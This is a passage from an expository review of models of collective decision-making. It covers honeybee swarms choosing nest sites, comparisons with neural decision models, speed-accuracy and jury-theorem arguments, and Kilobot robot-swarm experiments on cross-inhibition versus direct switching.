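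The model also predicts hysteresis. If the difference in value changes slowly, a group that favours one option switches only after the other is clearly better, and it switches back only after a clear change in the opposite direction. Nest sites seldom change in value this way during a decision, but food sources do as foragers deplete them, and researchers can vary the stimuli in laboratory tests of neurons. Pais and colleagues therefore suggest looking for hysteresis in foraging and in neurons as a sign of the same mechanism.

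### More than two sites

A swarm often considers more than two sites at once, and the two-site result does not fully hold in that case. *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (Reina, Marshall and colleagues, 2016) showed that with γ = ρ = v and α = 1/v, no rate of cross-inhibition can break a tie among three equal sites. This result also limits the explanation of how swarms wait between mediocre boxes, since a swarm with several equally poor options could wait for ever.

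The reason is visible in the same balance of gains and losses. With n equal sites, a small lead still grows only if σA² > γU. But each site now loses scouts to n − 1 rivals, so at the threshold the balance becomes

ρAU = αA + (n − 2)γU.

This is possible only if ρA is greater than (n − 2)γ. Since A must be smaller than 1/n, recruitment has to be more than n(n − 2) times as strong as discovery, which is 3 times for three sites, 8 for four and 15 for five. For two sites the formula gives zero, which is why the problem does not appear in the simpler model.

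Reina and colleagues vary r, the ratio of social interactions (recruitment and cross-inhibition) to individual actions (discovery and abandonment). For three or more equally good sites, they find three ranges. At low r, the swarm can only stay split. At intermediate r, both the split and a choice of any one site are stable, so the swarm decides only if chance or a head start pushes it far enough from the split. At high r, the split is unstable, so the swarm always chooses a site. The value of r needed to guarantee a choice rises with the square of the number of sites n, consistent with n(n − 2).

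High r is less helpful when one site is better than the others. Reina and colleagues give the example of a site of value 5 with two competitors of value 4.5. If r is below 2.1, the best site always leads, but with the support of fewer than half the scouts, which may not be enough for a quorum. If the swarm starts with r above 2.1, it may settle on a worse site. Starting with a low r and slowly raising it would let the best site take the lead and then gain more support. With competitors of value 4.85, no value of r makes the best site the only possible winner, but the worse sites are then nearly as good.

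Scouts could produce this gradual rise if each became more likely to signal over time. Reina and colleagues cite field observations that recruitment falls over time in easy choices and rises overall in difficult ones, such as a choice among five equal nests. This pattern is in the expected direction, but recruitment is only part of the ratio, which also includes stop signals and individual search.

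In their model, scouts from better sites also give more stop signals, whereas the earlier model by Pais and colleagues keeps the rate independent of value. The 2012 experiments cannot distinguish between these assumptions because the two boxes were identical.

### The comparison with neurons

Seeley and colleagues compared their swarm model with the leaky competing accumulator, which the psychologists Marius Usher and James McClelland developed to explain perceptual choices. In its basic form, two populations of neurons have activities x₁ and x₂, and receive inputs I₁ and I₂:

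dx₁/dt = I₁ − kx₁ − wx₂

dx₂/dt = I₂ − kx₂ − wx₁.

Each population's activity decays at rate k, and each population inhibits the other with strength w. Activity is also subject to random noise and cannot fall below zero. The first population whose activity reaches a threshold determines the choice.

Independent discovery corresponds closely to input, abandonment to leak, the stop signal to inhibition, and a quorum to the threshold. Recruitment has no counterpart in these two equations, though neuroscientists often add a term for active neurons exciting their own population.

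Subtracting the neural equations shows where the comparison starts to break down:

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (I₁ − I₂) + (w − k)(x₁ − x₂).

If w = k, the last term vanishes and the difference adds up the evidence, like the running total in the coin example. If the inputs are equal, a lead grows whenever w is greater than k, however strong the inputs are. This basic model therefore breaks ties between two poor options as readily as between two good ones. In the swarm model, the threshold depends on the options' value because the equations multiply the population sizes together and the populations draw on the same limited pool of scouts.

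That difference is as much between linear and non-linear models as between brains and swarms. Pais and colleagues note that an earlier neural model with S-shaped activation curves also has stable deadlocks that stronger inhibition can break. A difference in what happens after inhibition is harder to remove. A stopped scout can switch to the rival site, whereas an inhibited neuron stays in its own population and only becomes less active.

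The swarm equations reduce approximately to a single decision variable when the sites are good and similar in value. The total number of committed scouts then settles quickly, while the division between the sites shifts slowly. For v = 5 and σ = 2, a disturbance to the total fades about 100 times as fast as a small lead grows. Once the total has settled, the lead A − B is therefore nearly enough to describe the state of the swarm, much as one running total describes a neural decision. No scout can observe this lead, because it depends on the support for two separate places.

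### Responding only to strong opposition

In the basic model, a scout's chance of stopping rises in proportion to the number of rivals. A scout might instead ignore a few stop signals and respond only when they become frequent. March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel (2024), in *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making*, modelled this by replacing the rival fraction B in the inhibition term with an S-shaped function. One version is

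B/(1 + e^(−10(B − 0.3))),

which keeps inhibition weak until rivals make up about 30% of the scouts. When rivals make up 10%, its strength is 0.012 instead of 0.1. At 50% it is 0.44 instead of 0.5. The weak response at low numbers helps a site that is already ahead, because the few remaining supporters of the other site can hardly disrupt its dances.

March-Pons and colleagues tested several such functions on sites with qualities of 9 and 10. Compared with a proportional response, the S-shaped ones left almost no scouts at the losing site and sped up decisions. However, the swarm chose the better site less often, especially if inhibition switched on abruptly. The first site to pass the threshold could then suppress the other, even if it was ahead only by chance.

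The researchers combined these results in a score that multiplies the winning share by the probability of choosing the better site and divides by the time taken. The S-shaped responses scored higher under nearly all the conditions they tested. This ranking depends on how much one values speed, since a swarm that is right half as often but decides three times as fast gets a higher score. That may be reasonable for sites of quality 9 and 10, because the worse site is nearly as good, but the score would be a poor guide if the colony could die in winter at the worse site.

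The biological evidence for a threshold is also uncertain, because a model in which each signal has the same chance of taking effect fits the stop signals recorded in 2012 equally well. The S-shaped functions would be easier to justify for robots, which engineers can program to ignore weak opposition.

### Recruitment by pairs

Cross-inhibition is not the only way to break a tie. The same three physicists, March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel (2025), in *Symmetry breaking in collective decision-making through higher-order interactions*, modelled groups in which two supporters can recruit a third member together. Members never inhibit supporters of the rival option. For two equal options,

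dA/dt = πU − A + (λ₁A + λ₂A²)U,

and the equation for B has the same form. Here π is the rate of independent discovery, λ₁ the strength of recruitment by single supporters and λ₂ the strength of recruitment by pairs, all relative to the rate of abandonment. Physicists call an effect that requires more than two participants a higher-order interaction.

Without recruitment by pairs, any independent discovery keeps the tie stable, as in the bee model without stop signals. With it, a small lead grows if

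λ₂A² > π.

To break a tie, recruitment by pairs thus has to bring in more members than independent discovery does. If π = 0.05 and λ₂ = 1.5, the tie breaks once each option has more than 18% support. It breaks because an option with twice as many supporters has about four times as many pairs, so it attracts a disproportionate share of recruits. Ants can break a tie between two scent trails for the same reason, if they favour the stronger trail more than proportionately.

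When recruitment by pairs is strong, the transition can also be sudden. For π = 0.05 and λ₂ above about 2.1, the group can either stay split or agree over a range of λ₁, depending on how it started. A slight increase in signalling may then shift it from an even split to a large majority. Without discovery, every supporter eventually backs the same option, but the group can no longer learn about options that nobody supported at the start.

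The equations do not establish that bees use recruitment by pairs. Evidence that a scout picks one dance at random to follow suggests that she responds to each dancer separately. The mechanism may be more relevant to people, who often want to hear a view from more than one person before adopting it, and to robots designed to wait for two matching messages.

### Opinion dynamics for engineered groups

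Engineers need equations for individual members, because they cannot program the fraction of a population. Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, designed a model that keeps the pitchfork bifurcation but describes each agent separately. Agent i has an opinion xᵢ that is positive if it favours A, negative if it favours B and zero if it is undecided. The opinion changes according to

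dxᵢ/dt = −u_I dᵢxᵢ + u_S Σⱼ aᵢⱼS(xⱼ) + νᵢ.

The first term pulls agent i's opinion back towards zero, where dᵢ is the total weight the agent gives to its neighbours. The second term adds the neighbours' opinions, where aᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j. The function S levels off, so a neighbour with an extreme opinion has limited influence. The last term, νᵢ, is the agent's own information about A or B.

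Whether uninformed agents can break a tie depends only on the ratio u = u_S/u_I. If they all share an opinion y, that opinion stays constant when y = uS(y). If S is the hyperbolic tangent, the only solution for u ≤ 1 is y = 0, so everyone remains undecided. For u = 1.5, the stable solutions are about +1.29 and −1.29, and the group agrees on A or B. Gray and colleagues proved that this change from indecision to agreement, a bifurcation, occurs at u = 1 in any fixed network where every agent can influence every other, directly or indirectly.

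The network still affects which option wins. Near the bifurcation, an agent's information tilts the outcome in proportion to its eigenvector centrality, a measure of influence that is higher for agents whom influential neighbours listen to. A well-informed agent at the edge of the network may therefore affect the outcome less than a poorly informed one at its centre. Gray and colleagues also designed a rule by which agents adjust u until the group decides unanimously, and proved that it works. The rule automates the gradual increase in signalling that Pais and colleagues proposed for bees.

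This model has the same kind of pitchfork bifurcation as the bee model, but its agents follow different rules. They hold opinions of varying strength and continually observe those of their neighbours, whereas a scout in the bee model is either committed or uncommitted and changes state after particular encounters. Different rules can therefore break ties in the same way, so observing a pitchfork bifurcation in a group would not reveal which rule its members follow.

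### What mean-field equations leave out

The bee equations are mean-field, which means they describe average fractions in a very large population whose members are all equally likely to meet one another. An exact tie in these equations lasts forever, even above σ*, because nothing creates the first small lead. In a real swarm, a single scout finishing her dance early is enough to create that lead.

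Random events also disturb ties that are stable in the equations. For the two sites with v = 2 in the table, chance leads are typically about √(8.7/N) by a standard approximation, where N is the number of scouts. That is about 3 percentage points for 10,000 scouts, 17 for 300 and 30 for 100. A swarm with as few dancers as Seeley and Buhrman filmed might by chance reach a quorum for a poor site that it would reject in the mean-field model. Pais and colleagues simulated random errors in scouts' assessments, but not the randomness that comes from having a limited number of scouts. They also note that stronger cross-inhibition reduces the number of scouts committed at any one time, so the swarm saves energy but pools fewer assessments.

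The assumption that everyone can meet everyone matters less if the group is well connected. March-Pons and colleagues compared their equations for recruitment by pairs with simulations of 2,000 agents in random networks. The results agreed closely when agents had an average of 20 links, and less closely when they had an average of six. Scouts on a swarm mix somewhat as they move about between dances, but at any moment a scout can follow only nearby dancers.

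The equations also treat scouts as having no memory. Real dances get shorter with each return, so a bee that has danced for an hour is more likely to stop than one that has just begun, but α is the same for both. More importantly, the model returns every scout that stops to the uncommitted pool, while most real scouts that finish dancing for one site never dance for another. If scouts that quit after receiving stop signals also retire, the signals cannot refill the pool, and a lead can grow only while enough other scouts remain available. Cross-inhibition could still end a tie by attrition, because the side with fewer scouts would run out first. To find out which process ends a tie, researchers would have to follow marked bees after they receive stop signals and count how many later dance for the rival site.

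## Models of speed, accuracy and shared error

The equations for recruitment and inhibition show when a swarm settles on a site. Judging whether it has chosen well also requires a standard for a good choice. One standard from statistics is that a good method takes as little time as possible for a given error rate.

### Sequential tests and drift-diffusion

The test with the two coins, in which someone adds up evidence until the total crosses a threshold, is a sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, because this one stops early when the evidence is clear. For a 5% risk of error, it needs an average of about 130 tosses, while a test with the number of tosses fixed in advance needs about 270.

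Psychologists and neuroscientists use a continuous version called the drift-diffusion model. Movahedi and Zamani (2014), in *On Optimal Decision-Making in Ant Colonies*, describe it as a random walk along a line, with a constant tendency to move towards the better option. In symbols,

dx = m dt + c dW,

where x is the net evidence, m is the drift towards the better option and c dW is random noise. The decision comes when x reaches a threshold at +z or −z. The table uses the standard formulas for this model with c = 1.

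| Threshold z | Errors when m = 1 | Average time when m = 1 | Average time when the options are equal (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.93 | 4 |

Taking more time to make fewer errors is called the speed-accuracy trade-off, and ants make the same trade-off when they adjust their quorum.

### Which colonies could match the test

Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues (2009), in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, asked whether a colony could do as well as this test. They compared a model of the primate brain with one model of house-hunting ants and two of house-hunting bees. According to Movahedi and Zamani, only a bee model with direct switching, in which scouts for one site convert scouts for the other, came close to the optimum in a biologically plausible way.

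A simplified case shows why direct switching works. Suppose that every scout supports site A or site B, that none gives up without meeting a rival, and that supporters of A and B convert each other at rates a and b. A's share of the scouts then changes according to

dA/dt = (a − b)AB.

If the sites are equal, the right-hand side is zero, so the swarm keeps any lead that arose by chance, just as a running total keeps past evidence. If A is better, its share rises at a nearly constant rate while the split is near even, because the product AB is 0.25 at 50 to 50 and still 0.24 at 60 to 40. The lead therefore behaves much like x in the drift-diffusion model.

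In the ant model, recruiters switch sites at a fixed rate regardless of how many ants support the other site. If that rate is s in both directions, switching alone shrinks a lead at the rate 2s. With s = 0.05 per minute, half of any lead disappears in about seven minutes, so the colony gradually loses its early evidence. Movahedi and Zamani argue that ants could reach the optimum if the model included their response to the number of nestmates in a nest, but they did not finish the proof. They also start from the claim that real colonies usually decide optimally, while the experiments they rely on show only that colonies usually pick the better nest.

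Real bees do not meet the conditions for direct switching either. Scouts lose interest even in good sites, and the stop signal makes a rival uncommitted instead of converting her. Pais and colleagues found that their stop-signal model was not statistically optimal at the settings they studied. In some simulations, strengthening cross-inhibition enough to create a second stable state, for the worse site, sped up decisions without reducing accuracy. This would be impossible if the original process had been optimal.

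Comparing colonies with brains also leaves out how colonies get their evidence. UKRI's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insects*, a project description from the UK's public research funder, points out that colonies must actively sample their surroundings, whereas some neural models assume that evidence arrives at equal and constant rates. Raising the quorum cannot help a colony choose a good site that no scout has found.

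### Accuracy or value

Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014), in *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, challenge the use of the speed-accuracy trade-off as the standard for judging decisions. Many laboratory tasks reward only the correct answer, but in most natural choices an animal gets whatever its chosen option is worth, whether or not it was the best available, just as a swarm that moves into the second-best cavity still has a home.

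When two options are equally good, neither choice can be wrong, so the best policy is to take either one immediately. A drift-diffusion process has to wait until noise carries it to a threshold, and doubling the threshold from 1 to 2 quadruples the wait for no benefit. The model also responds only to the difference between options, so it treats a pair worth 0.5 and 1.5 just like a pair worth 3.5 and 4.5. Its thresholds can account for value only if the values are known beforehand. People in an experiment can learn them over many trials, but a swarm chooses a home without that kind of practice.

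Later analyses seemed to restore the case for the drift-diffusion model by showing that it was also optimal for choices rewarded by value. Marshall and Reina (2024), in *On aims and methods of collective animal behaviour*, trace that result to an assumption that each extra minute reduces the reward by the same fixed amount. In nature, delay more often brings a risk of losing the options, for example to a competitor. Suppose a group choosing now would pick the better option with probability 0.7, and another hour of assessment would raise this to 0.9. The table gives the average value the group can expect.

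| | Options worth 0.5 and 1.5 | Options worth 3.5 and 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose now | 1.20 | 4.20 |
| Wait an hour at a fixed cost of 0.1 | 1.30 | 4.30 |
| Wait an hour with a 10% risk of losing both options | 1.26 | 3.96 |

With a fixed cost, the group should wait in both cases. With a risk of loss, it should wait only when the options are poor, because it has less to lose. The stop-signal model similarly stays undecided between poor sites and chooses quickly between good ones. According to Marshall and Reina, that model prompted psychologists to look for the same effect in people, and experiments have found that people's decision times depend on the overall size of the values or stimuli.

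Accuracy remains the right goal for some decisions. Pirrone and colleagues give the example of a feeding animal that must judge whether a predator is near. It may die if it decides too slowly, and it goes hungry if it flees from every noise.

Colonies also have to stay together, a goal separate from both accuracy and value. With only two nests, the share of ants in the better one determines how divided the colony is. With five nests, 40% of the ants could be in the best one while the other 60% are either together in a second nest or spread evenly across the other four, 15% in each. Marshall and Reina cite work by Franks and colleagues showing that accuracy and cohesion become less closely linked as the number of nests grows.

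### Condorcet's theorem and the cost of shared error

When one answer is correct, a group can become more accurate by adding members. In *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008) state Condorcet's jury theorem for a choice between two answers, where each member independently has the same chance of being right, above 50% but below 100%. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

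For 11 members who are each right with probability 0.6, the chance that at least six are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11, ≈ 75%.

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of 11. With 101 members, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Eleven exact copies of one member are right only 60% of the time, because they all make the same mistakes.

Most groups fall between these extremes. If r is the correlation between any two members' votes, the share of correct votes varies from one occasion to the next as much as it would in a group of

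n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent members. This number is the group's effective size. For 101 members with r = 0.1, it is 101/11, or about 9.

| Correlation r | 11 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 51 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Effective size can never exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a million members are worth no more than ten.

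The formula describes how much the vote varies, but the majority's accuracy also depends on the source of the correlation. Suppose first that some occasions are harder than others, so the members' chance of being right varies around an average of 60%. If r is 0.1, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 73% of the time, much like the majority in a group of nine independent members. Now suppose instead that each member has a 32% chance of following one shared cue, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise judges alone. The correlation is again 0.1, but the majority in a group of 101 is right only 61% of the time. When the cue is wrong, each member has only a 41% chance of being right, so the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong. A group of 11 does better, at 68%, because its majority is sometimes right by chance even when the cue is wrong.

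Kao and Couzin (2014) found a similar effect in a model where members could follow either a shared cue or independent ones. Medium-sized groups were the most accurate. Marshall and Reina object that the result depends on fixing in advance how often members follow each cue. If members could adjust this, large groups would regain their advantage. In the example above, 101 members who ignored the shared cue would be right 98% of the time. The objection holds only if members can tell which cues they share, and an animal that sees only its own surroundings may be unable to.

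Majority rule is also an assumption. Animals watching for a predator can miss a real one or flee from nothing. Bose and colleagues (2017) describe a finding by Max Wolf and colleagues that a quorum can reduce both errors. For example, suppose each of 11 animals notices a predator 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 20% of the time. If the group flees when at least five react, it detects 90% of predators and has false alarms 5% of the time. Requiring a majority of six would cut false alarms to about 1%, but the group would miss a quarter of the predators. The best quorum therefore depends on how common predators are and how harmful each error is.

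### Copying attention but judging independently

The jury theorem treats votes as given, whereas scouts influence one another throughout the search. List and colleagues built a model that separates two kinds of influence. A scout that is not dancing finds site j and starts to dance for it in the next time step with probability

pⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼ + λfⱼ,

where πⱼ is her chance of finding the site unaided, fⱼ is the share of scouts dancing for it, and λ (lambda) is the weight of other scouts' dances. If πⱼ = 5%, λ = 0.8 and 30% of the scouts are dancing for the site, the probability is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%. With no dancers, it is 1%.

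Once at the site, a scout judges it for herself. She then dances for a time equal to the site's quality multiplied by a random error. Scouts therefore influence which sites others visit, but not how they rate them.

List and colleagues simulated 200 scouts choosing among five sites of quality 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. They ran the simulation 250 times for each combination of settings, with 300 time steps per run. A site was a clear winner if it had more than twice the support of any rival and over 20% of the scouts were dancing. Reliable scouts typically estimated the best site's quality at between 8 and 12, and unreliable ones at between 4 and 27.

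The table's second column comes from a simpler calculation, in which a dance's length in steps equals the site's quality. *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms* (Galla, 2010) showed that a simplified version of the model can be solved analytically. In *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023) later programmed small robots with fixed dance lengths.

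| Weight of others' dances (λ) | Long-run support for the two best sites | Best site won clearly, reliable scouts | Best site won clearly, unreliable scouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74% and 10% | 98% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 46% and 22% | 42% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 26% and 21% | 4% | 3% |

The calculation explains why copying attention matters so much. In the long run, support for site j settles at

fⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼqⱼf₀ / (1 − λqⱼf₀),

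where qⱼ is the site's quality and f₀ is the share of scouts not dancing. If λ = 0, support is simply proportional to quality, and the best two sites get 19% and 17%. With λ = 0.8, the bottom of the fraction is close to zero for the best site but not for the second-best, so an 11% difference in quality becomes a more than sevenfold difference in support. Copying can also go too far. If λ = 1, scouts visit only sites that others already advertise, and a swarm that starts with no dancers never finds any.

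Too little copying led mainly to indecision. For every combination in the table, a worse site won clearly in at most 5 of the 250 runs. Copying judgements did more damage. List and colleagues let some scouts join a dance without assessing the site, and dance for a time unrelated to its quality. When all scouts did this, support could cascade towards any site, and in one run it went to the second-worst. The same can happen when people choose a restaurant because it is full. If the earlier diners did the same, the crowd is weak evidence that the food is good.

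A scout who follows a dance and then inspects the site adds a new measurement, which helps to average out errors. A scout who only imitates the dance adds a vote without new information, like the copies in the jury example. Bees mostly inspect a site before they dance for it, so the model is realistic in separating how they find a site from how they judge it. *Independence and interdependence: lessons from the hive* recommends a similar division for institutions such as courts and legislatures, where members would rely on one another to set the agenda but choose independently.

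The model probably understates the harm done by unreliable scouts. Its errors multiply a site's quality, so unreliable scouts dance about 65% longer on average than accurate ones would, which strengthens recruitment. The errors are also independent between scouts. If every scout overrated the second-best site by 20%, it would seem to be worth 10.8, and copying attention would reliably lead the swarm to the wrong site. The model also has no stop signals, and every scout can see every dance.

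### The best feedback depends on the number of options

Even when members judge well, the strength of positive feedback affects what the group chooses. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) studied this effect using a general version of the function that describes ants on a double bridge. They scored decisions by multiplying the share of the group that committed to the best option by how often that option came first.

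With weak feedback, the best option always leads, but only slightly. In one case with three options, it had 36% of the group and the others had 32% each. Strong feedback leads nearly everyone to agree, but sometimes on a worse option that gained early support by chance. The score was highest near the feedback strength at which the group first becomes able to settle on more than one option. That strength rises in proportion to the number of options.

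In the double bridge model with N equal branches instead of two, the total pheromone needed for a small lead to grow is Nk/(n − 1) units. With k = 20 and n = 2, that is 40 units for two branches and 60 for three. A colony that maintains 50 units would therefore put 80% of its pheromone on one of two branches, but a third of it on each of three. Adding a third branch would turn a clear preference into an even split, although each ant still followed the same rule.

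Nicolis and colleagues argue that strong positive feedback makes this kind of apparent irrationality unavoidable. They suggest that this is why the preferences of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that spreads as a network of tubes, shift with the available foods. They attribute the greater consistency of *Temnothorax* ants to the weak feedback from tandem runs. The explanation is plausible, but the ants also create strong feedback when they carry nestmates after reaching a quorum, and they could be consistent because each ant follows a threshold rule.

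Nicolis and colleagues also conclude that this model has no trade-off between speed and accuracy, because a flow of individuals below its best value makes decisions both slower and worse. Above that value, however, a stronger flow makes decisions faster but less accurate.

### What optimality arguments can establish

An optimality argument identifies the behaviour that does best given a goal, a supply of information and a set of possible behaviours. Marshall and Reina want researchers to justify all three assumptions, because a wrong one can make sensible behaviour look like a mistake. Turtle ants, for example, sometimes choose longer routes than necessary between their nests. This is inefficient if the goal is a short network, but the longer routes make the network more robust and keep the traffic together. But a researcher who is free to choose the goal after observing the behaviour can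 make almost any behaviour look optimal.

The argument also depends on what natural selection has acted on. In honeybees and ants, most workers do not reproduce, so selection can favour behaviour that benefits the whole colony. Birds in a flock are mostly unrelated and compete with one another, so there is less reason to expect the flock to decide as well as possible. Marshall and Reina describe a model in which even perfectly rational members spread false information when they all decided at once, but the group regained its accuracy when the better-informed members decided first.

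Optimality arguments can be useful even when their assumptions turn out to be wrong. The 2009 analysis predicted direct competition between groups of scouts, and Pais and colleagues note that parallels with the brain helped guide the search for such mechanisms in bees. The experiments found that the groups do compete, but through stop signals instead of direct switching.

To show that a real colony is close to optimal, researchers would have to measure how errors and decision times change together as the colony varies its quorum, then compare the results with the best any method could achieve from the same scouts' assessments. If the colony's reward depends on the value of the option it chooses, they would also have to measure how much value the colony loses with each mistake. Showing that the colony usually picks the best site would not be enough, because many different mechanisms can do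 that.

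## Tests in robot swarms

Researchers have to infer which mechanism led an animal colony to a good choice. Engineers write a robot's rule themselves, so they know exactly what each robot does. They can also rerun the same robots with a different rule, which nobody can do with bees. If the outcome changes reliably, the rule is the likely cause.

Robot trials also test a decision rule more severely than equations do, because robots get stuck, make measurement errors and receive signals only from their neighbours. A successful trial shows that the rule can work under those conditions, but not that any animal follows it.

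Most of the trials below used Kilobots, robots 3.3 centimetres wide that move by vibrating on three thin legs. A Kilobot travels about one centimetre per second, exchanges infrared messages with others up to about 10 centimetres away, and shows its opinion with a coloured light.

### Two rules for changing an opinion

Each robot reads the opinion of one random neighbour at intervals. If that opinion conflicts with its own, the robot copies it at once under direct switching. Under cross-inhibition, the robot first becomes uncommitted and adopts an opinion only from the next message it reads.

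| Robot's opinion | Message | Direct switching | Cross-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Keeps A | Keeps A |
| A | B | Switches to B | Becomes uncommitted |
| None | B | Does not arise | Adopts B |

Physicists call direct switching the voter model. When the options are equal, the split between them stays the same on average, as it does with scouts that convert one another directly, although a small swarm may drift into agreement by chance.

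Cross-inhibition pushes the swarm away from a tie. If A, B and U are the shares of robots that support each option or neither, then for equal options

dA/dt = A(U − B) and dB/dt = B(U − A).

Suppose 50% of the robots support A, 30% support B and 20% are uncommitted. Support for A changes at the rate 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.05, and support for B at 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.09. Both lose supporters at first, but B loses them faster. In general, a lead grows at the rate U(A − B), where U is the uncommitted share, so it grows whenever some robots are uncommitted. A lead grows less readily in the bee equations because they also include abandonment and independent discovery.

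### From agreement to the best option

Neither rule takes account of an option's quality. Valentini describes how to add it by making each robot alternate between exploring its current option to estimate the quality and broadcasting its opinion for a time proportional to that estimate. After broadcasting, the robot reads its neighbours' opinions and applies its rule. A longer broadcast for a better option serves the same purpose as a scout's longer dance for a better site. Robots explore again even if they have kept their opinion, because a single estimate is unreliable.

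Suppose 25 robots support an option of quality 1 and broadcast for 40 seconds each, while 25 others support an option of quality 0.66 and broadcast for about 26 seconds each. The better option gets about 1,000 of the 1,660 seconds of broadcasting, so about 60% of the messages favour it, without any robot having to compare the two options.

Direct switching with broadcasts of this kind is the weighted voter model. It follows the same equation as direct switching between scouts, with the qualities q_A and q_B as the rates of conversion:

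dA/dt = (q_A − q_B)AB.

This is positive whenever A is better and both options have supporters, so the better option gains supporters even if it starts with only a small minority. It gains them slowly if the options are similar in quality. With qualities of 1 and 0.92, the change takes more than four times as long as with 1 and 0.66.

### Swarms with stubborn members

Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, compared the two rules in swarms of 100 Kilobots that had to agree on red or blue, two equal options. Some robots were stubborn, or "zealots" in physics, and broadcast an opinion but never changed it. The stubborn robots were split evenly between the colours, and so was the whole swarm at the start. The other robots could change their opinions every 30 seconds.

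| Rule | Stubborn robots | Flexible robots | Result over one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct switching | 20 | 80 | No agreement |
| Direct switching | 4 | 96 | Mostly undecided, with brief majorities |
| Cross-inhibition | 20 | 80 | Quick and lasting agreement |
| Cross-inhibition | 30 | 70 | Large majorities, but the swarm wavered more than once |

Each row is a single run, so the trials cannot show how often each result would occur. They are valuable for how well they match the theory.

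Let z be the share of the swarm that is stubborn on each side. Under direct switching, a lead of A − B among the flexible robots shrinks on average at the rate 2z(A − B), so any stubborn robots pull the others towards an even split. In a small swarm, random changes counteract this pull. According to a calculation from the team's equations for finite swarms, one stubborn robot on each side makes every split of the others equally likely in the long run. With two on each side, more than 80% of the flexible robots should favour the same colour about a fifth of the time, but such a majority cannot last. With ten on each side, a majority that large should hardly ever occur.

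Under cross-inhibition, the lead changes at the rate

(U − z)(A − B),

so it grows if the uncommitted robots outnumber the stubborn ones on each side. At a tie, a third of the flexible robots are uncommitted, which makes U equal to (1 − 2z)/3. This is greater than z only if z is below 20%. Cross-inhibition should therefore break a tie as long as stubborn members make up less than 40% of the whole swarm, which is the limit that Reina and colleagues report.

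The 40% limit applies to a very large swarm, and the swarm with 30 stubborn robots wavered although it was below that limit. The same formula suggests why. At a tie, U − z is 17 percentage points with 20 stubborn robots but 8 points with 30, so the push towards agreement is about half as strong and chance can more easily shift a swarm of 100 robots from one option to the other.

Group size affects the rules differently. If members occasionally change their opinions at random, a small group using direct switching can still agree temporarily, but this agreement disappears as the group grows. In simulations with 200 members, cross-inhibition kept a stable majority even when random changes were ten times as frequent as those that made direct switching unstable.

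### Asocial updates

*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of disturbance with one model. A robot may hear a stubborn neighbour, sense its surroundings instead of listening, or receive a message that an attacker has altered. In each case it makes an asocial update, a change of opinion not based on a fair sample of the other members' opinions.

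These disturbances have two parameters, the share η of updates that are asocial and the share η_A of asocial updates that favour option A. If 10 robots in a swarm of 100 are stubborn and three of them support A, then η = 0.1 and η_A = 0.3. A swarm behaves the same way on average if its robots instead check the floor for themselves one time in ten and find A on 30% of those checks.

With asocial updates, the equation for the weighted voter model becomes

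dA/dt = (1 − η)(q_A − q_B)AB + η(η_A − A).

The first term favours the better option, and the second pulls A's support towards η_A. When the options are similar in quality, the first term is weak and a few asocial updates can outweigh it. If the qualities are 1 and 0.92 and asocial updates are unbiased (η_A = 0.5), the better option ends up with 94% support when 1% of updates are asocial, but only 66% when 10% are.

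If robots using cross-inhibition first become uncommitted when asocial information contradicts their opinion, the swarm can agree until about 40% of updates are asocial, the same limit as for stubborn robots. If the robots adopt the new opinion directly, the limit falls to about 17%.

Zakir and colleagues warn that the three disturbances are equivalent only on average. In a real arena, for example, stubborn robots that happen to gather in one corner could influence their neighbours far more than the same number of altered messages spread across the swarm.

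### Trials with 50 robots

To test these predictions, the team put 50 Kilobots on a one-metre-square floor of red and blue tiles. The robots had to choose a colour, and the tiles transmitted noisy readings of each colour's quality. When a robot made an asocial update, it adopted the colour of the tile beneath it. By changing the mix of tiles, the researchers could make the worse colour easier to find without changing its quality.

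The researchers tested both rules with quality ratios (worse to better) of 0.92 and 0.66, and with the better colour on 50% or 30% of the tiles. They ran three trials of each of the eight combinations, starting with 25 robots on each side. A trial ended when one option had held 70% support for a minute, or after 20 minutes.

The table shows the results of simple equations for the two rules in these conditions, given an even start and one asocial update in ten. Each cell lists support for the better option first, then for the worse one. Under cross-inhibition, the remaining robots are uncommitted.

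| Quality ratio | Asocial updates favouring the better option | Direct switching | Cross-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 50% | 66% and 34% | 83% and 7% |
| 0.92 | 30% | 48% and 52% | 4% and 89% |
| 0.66 | 50% | 86% and 14% | 85% and 6% |
| 0.66 | 30% | 80% and 20% | 77% and 10% |

The rules differ most when the options are similar. If asocial updates then favour the worse option, direct switching leaves the swarm split, while cross-inhibition produces a large majority for that option. When one option is clearly better, the swarm usually chooses it under either rule.

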